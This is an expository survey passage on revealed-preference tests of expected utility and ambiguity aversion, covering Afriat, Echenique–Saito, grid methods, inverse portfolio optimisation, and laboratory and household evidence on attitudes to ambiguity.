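Some utility function over pairs of payments explains both choices. In choice A she could have afforded the B bundle but turned it down. In choice B the A bundle would have cost $43.20, more than she had. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) reviews the general result, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Choices are consistent with maximising some utility function exactly when no chain of comparisons between a chosen bundle and an affordable rejected one leads from a bundle back to itself, with at least one rejected bundle strictly cheaper than the one chosen over it. Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

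Expected utility requires more. If p is the chance of state 1, her best choice satisfies

p·u′(x₁) / [(1 − p)·u′(x₂)] = price in state 1 / price in state 2

In choice A she has more money in state 2. If she is risk averse, u′(40) is at least u′(60), so the odds p/(1 − p) are at most 0.8 and p is at most 0.44. In choice B she has more money in state 1, so the odds are at least 1.2 and p is at least 0.55. She buys more of the more expensive claim both times, and no single belief is consistent with both choices.

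Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the general condition in 2015. The condition covers any list of pairs of amounts in which the first amount in each pair is larger than the second, and each choice and each state appears as often on the left as on the right. For every such list, the product of the price ratios, left over right, must not exceed one. Here the pairs are ($60 in state 2, $40 in state 1) from choice A and ($50 in state 1, $40 in state 2) from choice B. The product is (50/40) × (48/40) = 1.5, which violates the condition.

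The condition is necessary because each price is proportional to a probability times a marginal utility. In a balanced list the probabilities and the constants of proportionality cancel. Only ratios of marginal utilities remain, and each is at most one because marginal utility falls as the amount rises. Echenique and Saito proved the harder converse, that choices satisfying the condition always have an explanation. A computer can run the test as a linear program (*Revealed Rationality*, 2026). After taking logarithms, the program searches for probabilities, marginal utilities and one constant per choice that match the prices and put the marginal utilities in the right order.

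### Checking a grid instead of every bundle

The Echenique–Saito test assumes risk aversion, so someone who likes gambling can fail it even though she maximises expected utility. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, removed this assumption. A budget contains infinitely many bundles, but they proved that the observer needs to check only those in which each amount is either zero or one that the investor chose. In the example the amounts are 0, 40, 50 and 60, which gives a grid of 16 bundles.

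Choices A and B alone imply contradictory beliefs. In choice A she could have swapped the two amounts and had $60 in state 1 and $40 in state 2 for $44, which is $2 less than she spent. She refused, so she must think state 2 more likely. In choice B the swapped bundle would have cost $39.20, and she refused it, so she must think state 1 more likely. If her belief stayed the same, she can't be someone who cares only about the probability of receiving each amount, whether or not she maximises expected utility. But her belief might have changed between the choices because she took a high price as a sign that a state was likely.

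The grid method is a linear program if the observer knows the probabilities. Otherwise, the program contains products of unknown probabilities and unknown utilities, which are harder to handle. With two states, he can fix the chance of state 1 at 0.01, 0.02 and so on to 0.99, and run at most 99 linear tests. The method also works for budgets that are not straight lines, such as those of an investor who cannot insure against every state. The published version, *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty* (2020), covers tests with and without risk aversion.

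### Tests for ambiguity aversion

For maxmin with two states, Christopher Chambers, Echenique and Saito found a similar test in 2016. The equation for the best choice stays the same, but the investor uses her lowest chance of state 1 when she is richer in that state and her highest chance when she is richer in state 2. If she has equal amounts, she can use any chance in between. The investor with choices A and B fails this test too, because her highest chance would have to be at most 0.44 and her lowest at least 0.55. Doubt about the odds makes people reluctant to take either side of a bet, but this investor took both sides at bad prices.

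The next four choices do call for a set of priors.

| Price ratio, state 1 to state 2 | Buys for state 1 | Buys for state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $80 | $60 |
| 2 | $81 | $108 |
| 1/3 | $110 | $55 |
| 3 | $55 | $110 |

A maxmin investor with log utility who puts the chance of state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6 would choose exactly these bundles. Expected utility cannot explain them. Let o be the odds of state 1. The first two choices give u′(60)/u′(80) = 2o and u′(81)/u′(108) = 2/o. Multiplying these equations cancels the odds, and since u′(81) is no larger than u′(80), u′(60)/u′(108) must be at least 4. The last two choices require u′(55)/u′(110) to equal both 3o and 3/o. Since 55 is less than 60 and 110 is more than 108, this ratio must also be at least 4. The odds would then have to be both at least 4/3 and at most 3/4, which is impossible.

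With more than two states, the observer no longer knows in advance which prior is the worst case for each bundle, and Chambers, Echenique and Saito characterise maxmin only for risk-neutral investors. Bayer, Bose and colleagues (2013), in *Ambiguity Revealed*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for variational preferences and for the smooth rule, with maxmin and the multiplier rule as special cases. The grid method can also test maxmin and variational preferences, but the computations are heavy with more than two states.

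### Scoring near-misses

Nearly everyone fails an exact test after enough choices, so the observer needs a measure of how badly they fail. The usual one is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. The observer compares each chosen bundle only with bundles that cost at most a share e of what the investor spent, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. For choices A and B, the index is 1 if the observer allows any utility function. If he requires expected utility, the grid method gives 0.98, because the swapped bundle in choice B costs 98% of what she spent. She behaves like someone who maximises expected utility but ignores savings of 2%.

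Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, think shrinking budgets is the wrong correction, because expected utility restricts the relation between prices and marginal utilities, and shrinking a budget doesn't change relative prices. They propose the smallest distortion of relative prices that would make the choices consistent. When the probabilities are unknown, the distortion compares one choice with another, and in the example it is 1.2/0.8 − 1 = 0.5. They also show that the same number measures how much her beliefs, or her utility in each state, would have to vary between choices. Here the odds she gives to state 1 would have to differ by a factor of 1.5.

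The same behaviour looks very different on the two scores. The efficiency index is useful for measuring how much the chooser's inconsistency costs her, and the distortion for judging whether a fitted belief means anything. Because the distortion depends on the worst violation, a single careless choice can determine it. Echenique and colleagues therefore suggest recalculating it without one or two of the choices.

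A good score means little if random choices would score as well. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed simulating people who pick random points on the same budget lines. On the two budget lines in the example, random choices would violate the generalised axiom 13% of the time and the Echenique–Saito condition 36% of the time, so two choices are a weak test of either theory. Polisson and colleagues compare theories using an index due to Reinhard Selten, which subtracts the pass rate of random choices from the pass rate of real people's choices.

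### When estimates approach the truth

Suppose the choices pass the test and the observer finds a utility function that explains them all. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show in *Recovering Utility* that his estimate may not approach the true function as he collects more choices, even if the utility function is identified.

Their counterexample is simple. Let u be the investor's true utility function, and let the observer's estimate after k choices be

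uₖ = βₖ + u/k

where βₖ is a constant. Each estimate ranks all options exactly as she does, so it explains every choice she has made or will make. But as k grows the estimates flatten into a constant, and someone with constant utility does not care what she gets. The observer cannot prevent this by requiring every estimate to have the same overall size, because he can choose βₖ to make up the difference.

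Chambers and colleagues solve the problem by using payments in money. More money in every state is better for everyone, so the observer can set the utility of the smallest payment at 0 and that of the largest at 1, and the estimated utility function can no longer flatten. They prove that if the estimated preferences approach the true ones, the estimated utility function and the estimated rule for combining the expected utilities of the different states also approach the true ones. For a maxmin investor, the estimated set of priors therefore approaches the true set. The result also covers variational preferences, where the observer wants to estimate the cost of each prior as well as the utility function.

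Estimated preferences converge to the investor's true preferences if she makes a growing number of choices between two options, spread over the whole range of possible payments. This holds for any estimate that is continuous, ranks more money above less, and reproduces all her choices, including her indifferences.

These results assume that she makes no mistakes. Chambers and colleagues also consider an investor who sometimes picks the worse option but always has a better than even chance, by some fixed margin, of picking the better one. The observer selects the utility function that explains the largest number of choices. In one version of their model, his error after n choices is, with high probability, at most of the order

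(1/√n)^(1/D)

where D is the number of states. To halve this bound he needs 4^D times as many choices, which is 16 times as many with two states and about a million times as many with ten. The true error may fall faster, but the bound suggests that experiments should use few states or assume a particular form for the utility function.

### Finding the parameters that make portfolios nearly optimal

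In inverse optimisation, the observer writes down the investor's problem with a few unknown parameters, solves it for many parameter values, and keeps the values whose solutions come closest to the portfolios she held. A common measure of closeness is the sum over dates of the squared distance between the observed and predicted portfolios. The method can be used even when no parameter value explains the data exactly.

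Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, tested the method on simulated investors, whose true preferences they knew. Each investor weighed the average return of a portfolio against its variance, and some also cared about trading costs or the carbon footprint of their holdings. The investors could not sell short. In each of 100 trials, an investor chose among ten assets 100 times, and the program then estimated her preferences from those choices.

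| Parameter | True values | Average error | Mean squared error | Trials in which the 95% interval contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 1 to 10 | +4.33 | 29.0 | 0% |
| Trading cost | 0 to 0.5 | −0.26 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Carbon penalty | 0 to 2 | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0% |

The estimates of risk aversion were useless. Cha and colleagues write that they recovered trading costs accurately, but an average error of 0.26 is large when the true values are at most 0.5. They also write that in most settings their intervals contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time, which is inconsistent with their own figures. In a second experiment, where variances rose by 30% or trading costs rose by 20%, the intervals for risk aversion contained the true value only 39% and 32% of the time, respectively.

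The program got these results under favourable conditions, since it knew the exact means and covariances that the investors used and did not have to infer any beliefs. One likely cause of the failure is that the inputs varied too little. Cha and colleagues prove that the parameters are unique if, among other conditions, the inputs change enough for the investor to hold different sets of assets at different dates. But their simulation appears to draw the means and covariances only once per trial. They point to very cautious investors, for whom a small change in the portfolio implies a large change in risk aversion.

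They also sketch a version for an investor who uses the worst means and covariances within some distance of her estimates. This version takes that distance as given, so it does not recover how much ambiguity she perceives.

### Learning the set of priors from bets

Other researchers have tried to learn the rule itself that a person uses to evaluate risk. Jonathan Li applied inverse optimisation to convex risk measures, and Anirudha Majumdar and co-authors worked with coherent ones. A coherent risk measure is the highest expected loss over a set of priors, so someone who minimises it follows the maxmin rule with linear utility. A convex risk measure also assigns a penalty to each prior, as variational preferences do.

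A few bets can narrow down such a set. Suppose an investor with linear utility accepts a bet that wins $100 if a company's shares rise and loses $60 otherwise. The lowest probability of a rise in her set is then at least 60/160 = 0.375. If she refuses the bet when the loss is $80, that lowest probability is below 80/180 ≈ 0.444.

With more states, every bet she accepts rules out all priors that give it a negative expected value. A bet she refuses shows that at least one of her priors gives it a negative expected value. The observer can start with all possible priors, remove those that her accepted bets rule out, and check that each refused bet has a negative expected value under some remaining prior. If any refused bet fails this check, no set of priors explains her choices. Otherwise, the remaining set is the largest one that fits, and her actual set may be much smaller. To narrow it further,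 he has to offer her bets close to the point where she switches between accepting and refusing. If her utility is not linear, he first needs to estimate it from bets with known odds.

### Warning signs

A computer will return estimates even when the data contain almost no information about the parameters. Suppose an observer has 20 records of our investor's stock holding and knows her estimated Sharpe ratio each time. The investor follows the maxmin formula (θ − κ)/(γσ), with γ = 3 and κ = 0.1, but her actual share differs from the formula's value by a random error of about five percentage points.

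| Her estimated Sharpe ratio | 95% interval for γ | Rise in squared error if he assumes no doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 in half the records, 0.32 in the others | 1.8 to 8.8 | about 5% |
| 0.2 in half the records, 0.4 in the others | 2.7 to 3.5 | more than 100% |

In the first case, an investor with γ = 4.5 who trusts her estimate fits the records almost as well as the true values do. So does every combination of γ and κ in between for which γ + 15κ = 4.5. Statisticians call this a flat likelihood. The program will still pick one combination, perhaps only because the search began near it. To detect the problem, the observer can fix γ at a series of values, fit κ again for each one, and see how much the fit worsens. In this example the likelihood is flat because prices vary too little. With a range this narrow, he would need 500 records to match the precision of 20 records over the wider range.

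Estimates may also depend on the belief that the observer assumed. If he sets her Sharpe ratio too high by the same amount in every record, his estimate of κ rises by that amount and the fit stays exactly as good, so no measure of fit can reveal the error. He should repeat the estimation with several plausible beliefs. If the estimate of a parameter moves one for one with the assumed belief, as that of κ does here, the data cannot separate the parameter from the belief. The estimate of γ stays the same in this case, because it depends only on how strongly she responds to changes.

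An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by setting a wide range of prices and stating the odds of some of the bets. Someone who studies market data cannot set the prices, and prices often move most when investors change their beliefs.

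## What experiments and household data have found

Researchers have measured attitudes to ambiguity in laboratory experiments with students and in household surveys. These attitudes differ a great deal from person to person, and the estimated share of people who are averse to ambiguity depends heavily on the method.

### Portfolios in the laboratory

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, gave 154 students and staff at Berkeley 50 budgets each to divide among three claims. Each claim paid one token, worth 50 cents, in one of three states. The subjects knew that state 2 had a one-third chance, but they knew only that the chances of states 1 and 3 added up to two thirds. The computer drew new prices for every round, and at the end each subject received the payoff from one randomly chosen round.

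A subject can remove all the ambiguity by buying equal amounts for states 1 and 3, because she then receives that amount with probability exactly two thirds. Ahn and colleagues excluded portfolios that were completely safe or paid nothing in some state, then counted how often the amounts for two states were nearly equal. This happened for the two ambiguous states in 32.4% of the remaining portfolios, compared with 26.4% and 28.2% for the pairs that included state 2. The gap suggests some aversion to ambiguity. It also favours rules with a kink, such as maxmin, over the smooth rule, under which a person would almost never choose exactly equal amounts at randomly drawn prices.

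They then estimated each subject's absolute risk aversion and an ambiguity parameter α. The subject acts as if the ambiguous state in which she has less money had probability ⅔α and the other ambiguous state had probability ⅔(1 − α), so a subject with α = ½ maximizes expected utility and treats the two states as equally likely. At the 5% level, α could not be distinguished from ½ for 65.6% of subjects, while 24.7% were averse to ambiguity and 9.7% sought it. The median α was 0.506. A subject at the 90th percentile, with an α of 0.632, would buy equal amounts for the two ambiguous states at any price ratio between 0.58 and 1.72.

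Some subjects also bought nearly equal amounts for state 2 and one of the ambiguous states, which ambiguity aversion cannot explain. When Ahn and colleagues added a parameter for giving extra weight to bad outcomes even if the odds are known, the share of subjects averse to ambiguity fell to 10.4%.

The main weakness is that 50 choices may be too few to detect a mild attitude toward ambiguity, so some people classed as neutral may not be. Choices from straight budget lines also provide little evidence about ambiguity seeking, which the estimates can distinguish from neutrality only by assuming a particular form of utility.

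In 2010 Peter Bossaerts and three co-authors let people trade ambiguous claims in an experimental market. According to Ahn and colleagues, attitudes to ambiguity varied substantially, this variation affected prices, and the most ambiguity-averse traders refused to hold ambiguous claims. Market data are less suited to measuring one person's attitude, because nobody observes what each trader believes.

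### Ambiguity and compound odds

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked whether people dislike ambiguity because they have trouble with odds that come in two stages. He had 142 people at the University of British Columbia bet on the colour of a ball from each of four urns, which held ten balls each:

- Urn 1 held five red balls and five black ones.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mix.
- For urn 3, someone drew a number from 0 to 10 to fix the number of red balls.
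- Urn 4 was all red or all black, with equal chances.

A bet on urn 1, 3 or 4 wins with probability one half. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars for 104 subjects and 20 for the other 38. Each subject stated the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, and sold it if a random offer was higher.

| | Same price for urns 1, 3 and 4 | Different prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same price for urns 1 and 2 (neutral to ambiguity) | 22 | 6 | 28 |
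| Different prices for urns 1 and 2 | 1 | 113 | 114 |

If the two attitudes were unrelated, only four or five people would be in the top left cell. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of maxmin assumes expected utility for known odds, so someone who follows it should give urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price even if she dislikes urn 2. Only one of the 114 people showed this pattern. The rest fell mainly into two groups of about equal size. One group valued urns 1 and 4 equally and urn 3 less, and the other liked urn 1 best and urn 4 least.

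Halevy's classification doesn't allow for mistakes in the prices people state. An ambiguity-neutral person whose prices for urns 1 and 2 differ by five cents is classified as non-neutral, and someone who carelessly enters the same price for all four urns is classified as neutral and able to handle compound odds correctly.

Later experiments found a weaker link between aversion to ambiguity and difficulty with compound odds. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido found that most ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to treat compound odds as equivalent to simple ones. Almost a quarter of the subjects who did so were not neutral to ambiguity, all of them from the more quantitatively trained part of the sample. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), Berger and Bosetti studied students and policy makers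 and found that most people handle compound odds correctly if the numbers are simple enough. In their data, the link with ambiguity was much stronger when the first stage was subjective than when its odds were known. Difficulty with compound odds therefore probably explains some aversion to ambiguity, but not all of it.

### American households

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles*, ran a version of Ellsberg's two-urn experiment with 3,258 members of the American Life Panel, an internet survey, in the spring of 2012. Respondents chose between a box with 50 purple and 50 orange balls and a box with 100 balls in an unknown mix, and could win $15 if the ball drawn was purple. If a respondent preferred the known box, the next question reduced its purple balls to 25. If she preferred the unknown box, the next question increased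 them to 75. After at most four rounds, her choices gave her matching probability, the known chance of winning that she finds as good as a draw from the unknown box. A matching probability of 40% means that she would give up ten percentage points of her chance of winning to avoid the ambiguity. Her attitude to risk doesn't affect her matching probability, because the prize is the same for both boxes.

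In the first round, 52% chose the known box, 38% chose the unknown one and 10% were indifferent. The average matching probability was 1.8 percentage points below 50%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Dimmock and colleagues then compared respondents' answers with what they owned, controlling for wealth, income, education, risk aversion, financial literacy, trust and other characteristics.

| Holding | Average | Change if aversion to ambiguity is one standard deviation higher |
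|---|---|---|
| Owns any stock | 23% | −2.0 points |
| Owns any stock, among people with at least $500 in financial assets | 37.3% | −3.7 points |
| Share of financial assets in stock, among stockholders | 51.4% | −4.0 points |
| Owns foreign stock | 13.3% | −2.6 points |

People who were more averse to ambiguity were more likely to own shares in their own employer, which they may see as less ambiguous. They were also more likely to have sold stock during the 2008–09 financial crisis. The link between ambiguity aversion and stock ownership was stronger among people who knew less about the stock market.

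These effects are too small to explain why most households own no stock. Respondents who chose the known box were 3.9 percentage points less likely to own stock than the others. Even if aversion to ambiguity caused the whole difference, closing the gap would raise ownership only from 23% to about 25%. When Dimmock and colleagues put their estimates into the market model of Bossaerts and his co-authors, attitudes to ambiguity raised the reward for holding shares. Variation between people dampened the effect, since those who like ambiguity buy what the others avoid.

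The survey shows correlations, and its measurements are noisy. Two follow-up questions checked each person's matching probability by offering a known chance ten points above it and then ten points below. Thirty percent of respondents contradicted their earlier answers on the first question, and 14% did on the second. Excluding these people raises the estimated effect on stock ownership from 2.0 to 2.5 points, as expected if noise was hiding part of the effect, but also makes the estimate less precise. Respondents could not choose the winning colour, so distrust of the unknown box might have affected their answers, but a separate group of 250 who could choose gave similar answers.

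The survey also found that aversion to ambiguity was more common among college graduates and less common among people who contradicted themselves. Both correlations were weak, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if this aversion were a mistake caused by poor reasoning about probabilities.

### Measuring attitudes without knowing beliefs

Ellsberg's boxes are convenient because a neutral person has no reason to think purple more likely than orange. With a real event, such as a rise in the stock market, a person may prefer to bet on a coin toss because she dislikes ambiguity or because she thinks a rise unlikely. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016) separate these two explanations in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*. They divide the possible outcomes into three events, exactly one of which will happen, and elicit six matching probabilities, one for each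 event and one for each pair.

Suppose an investor gives these answers about a stock's return over the next year.

| She wins if the stock | Matching probability |
|---|---|
| A: loses more than 9% | 21% |
| B: returns between −9% and 18.5% | 45% |
| C: gains more than 18.5% | 29% |
| A or B | 61% |
| A or C | 45% |
| B or C | 69% |

For someone neutral to ambiguity, the first three answers add up to 100% whatever she believes, and the last three to 200%, because each event belongs to two pairs. The averages are then always ⅓ and ⅔. This investor's averages are 0.317 for single events and 0.583 for pairs, and the two indices measure how she departs from neutrality:

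- aversion: b = 1 − 0.583 − 0.317 = 0.10
- insensitivity: a = 3 × [⅓ − (0.583 − 0.317)] = 0.20

The first index is positive if her values for a bet on an event and a bet on its opposite add up to less than the value of a sure win. The second is positive if she distinguishes too little between likely and unlikely events. At a = 1, she would value bets on single events and bets on pairs of events equally.

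With one more assumption, the answers also reveal her beliefs. Suppose her matching probability m for any event that is neither impossible nor certain is a straight-line function of the chance p she would give it if she were neutral. Then

m = (a − b)/2 + (1 − a)·p

which here is 0.05 + 0.8p. Her chances for the three events are therefore (0.21 − 0.05)/0.8 = 20%, 50% and 30%. These are close to the chances in our reference model, if we treat the yearly return as normal with a mean of 8% and a volatility of 20%. The six answers determine four unknowns, so two are left over as a check on the straight line. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021), in *Belief hedges*, extended the method to more than three events. The simplest of their designs asks about each event and its opposite, so that every possible outcome wins in exactly half of the questions.

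The indices can also be interpreted under α-maxmin if the set of priors contains every mixture of the investor's baseline beliefs with another probability law, where the other law has a weight of at most a. Then b = (2α − 1)·a, so this investor has an α of 0.75, and the chance of event A ranges from 16% to 36% across her set of priors. A differently shaped set can fit the same choices with a different α, as in the earlier three-state example.

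Baillon and colleagues tried the method on 104 students in Rotterdam, who bet €20 on how the Amsterdam stock index would move during the session of about 25 minutes. In the group without time pressure, b was −0.07, a slight liking for ambiguity, and a was 0.15. Other students had 25 seconds for each question, which raised a to 0.34 and left b about the same. This supports interpreting b as taste and a as understanding. The sample is small, the horizon is very short for an investor, and some students gave erratic answers, such as valuing an event above a pair of events that included it.

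### Unlikely events and losses

Insensitivity can make the same person averse to ambiguity for some events and ambiguity-seeking for others. The investor in the last example values an event she thinks 90% likely at 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 77%, but one she thinks 10% likely at 13%, above her belief. She is neutral towards events she thinks 25% likely. According to *Belief hedges*, experiments generally find this pattern, with strong aversion to ambiguity for likely gains, weaker aversion for moderately likely ones and a liking for ambiguity for unlikely ones.

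The pattern reverses for losses. People tend to avoid ambiguity when a loss is unlikely and seek it when a loss is likely, and overall they seek ambiguity about losses more often than they avoid it. In *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) found that their data fitted best with prospect theory, which treats gains and losses separately and distorts probabilities, and to a lesser extent with α-maxmin. Models in which a person has the same attitude to ambiguity in every case failed to explain most of the patterns.

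There is least evidence about rare events such as market crashes. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu point out that researchers had virtually ignored such events, partly because subjects take them seriously only when the stakes are large. In their own experiment, people could win or lose €300.

### How far the estimates agree

The three studies that classify individuals disagree about how many people are neutral.

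| Study | Averse | Neutral | Seeking | Who counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | 24.7% | 65.6% | 9.7% | anyone whose estimate is not significantly different from neutral |
| Ahn and colleagues, allowing for pessimism | 10.4% | 83.1% | 2.6% | the same |
| Halevy | 80.3% averse or seeking | 19.7% | | anyone who states exactly equal prices |
| Dimmock and colleagues | 52% | 10% | 38% | anyone who answers "indifferent" to the first question |

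Much of the disagreement comes from the last column. Ahn and colleagues attribute small deviations to error, while the other two studies count them as attitudes. If errors are as likely to make a neutral person look averse as seeking, they cancel out in the difference between the averse and seeking shares. That difference is 15 points in the first row and 14 in the survey, so those two studies agree much better on how far people lean towards aversion than on how many are neutral.

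The way researchers pay people could also hide some ambiguity aversion. If they pay for only one randomly chosen question, someone who bets on red in one question and on black in another can treat the random selection as a coin toss, which removes the ambiguity as in Raiffa's argument. Ahn and colleagues thought this unlikely in their experiment because subjects did not know the later budgets in advance. *Randomize at your own Risk* reports a direct test in which more than 400 people in five groups chose between known and unknown bets.

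People are fairly consistent within a session. In the Rotterdam experiment, the correlation between the two halves was 0.76 for b and 0.77 for a in the group without time pressure, and 0.89 for b and 0.70 for a in the group with it. These correlations are little evidence of whether an attitude lasts for years. Attitudes also depend on which uncertainty people face. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the same person can look neutral if the three events are drawing a red ball, an odd-numbered ball of another colour and an even-numbered ball of another colour, and averse if they are drawing a red, a black and a yellow ball.

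An estimate from small bets can also be badly wrong at larger stakes. In *Measuring ambiguity attitude* (2017), Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues derived a measure from the multiplier rule and applied it to American and Dutch population samples. Suppose a person with linear utility thinks purple has a 50% chance and is indifferent between a $15 bet on purple from the unknown box and a known 40% chance of $15. The multiplier rule then implies a penalty c of about 18. With the same c and a prize of $150, she would accept a known chance of only 8% in place of the unknown box. Under maxmin, that chance would stay at 40%.

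In *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker measured ambiguity aversion and ambiguity insensitivity among Dutch households. Insensitive people were less likely to own stocks or a private business, while aversion was only weakly related to stock ownership.

A more ambitious approach estimates beliefs and attitudes to ambiguity together from choices between lotteries. In the blog post *Recovery of Implied Uncertainty for Ambiguity Averse Agent*, jbdenniso argues that most psychological studies use a maxmin framework that cannot recover what people believe about the hidden odds. The post proposes using the smooth rule with a flexible distribution for those beliefs, and varying both the width and the midpoint of the range of possible odds. When the program was tested on known parameters, its estimates of the attitude to ambiguity had an average bias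 of 1.9%. The test shows that the program works if people follow the smooth rule, but it does not show whether they do.

### Maxmin as a description of people

Ahn and colleagues found nobody with an α of 1, which they describe as the behaviour consistent with maxmin, and rejected that value for every subject who was averse to ambiguity. But in their model, α = 1 means that the subject considers every chance from 0 to ⅔ possible for each ambiguous state. A subject with an α of 0.632 makes the same choices as a maxmin investor who thinks each of those states has a chance between 25% and 42%. The results therefore rule out maxmin over the full range of chances, but not over a narrower one.

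Attitudes to unlikely events are harder to reconcile with the maxmin rule, because a maxmin investor never values a bet above her belief. With the same shape of set as before, maxmin requires the indices a and b to be equal. The Rotterdam students without time pressure had an a of 0.15 and a b of −0.07, which corresponds to an α of about 0.27, closer to planning for the best case than for the worst. The 38% of American respondents who chose the unknown box do not fit maxmin either, unless they thought purple more likely than orange or answered carelessly.

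Some people also avoid ambiguity when worst-case reasoning would favour it. Jabarian (2022) documents people choosing known odds over ambiguous ones even though the known odds are objectively worse. To illustrate, suppose a bet pays if two balls drawn with replacement from an urn of red and black balls have the same colour. The chance is 50% if the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, 52% if the mix is 60:40, and never below 50%. A maxmin bettor would therefore choose an urn with an unknown mix over one known to be 50:50 if the unknown urn paid even a cent more. No set of priors over the mix would explain a preference for the 50:50 urn in that case.
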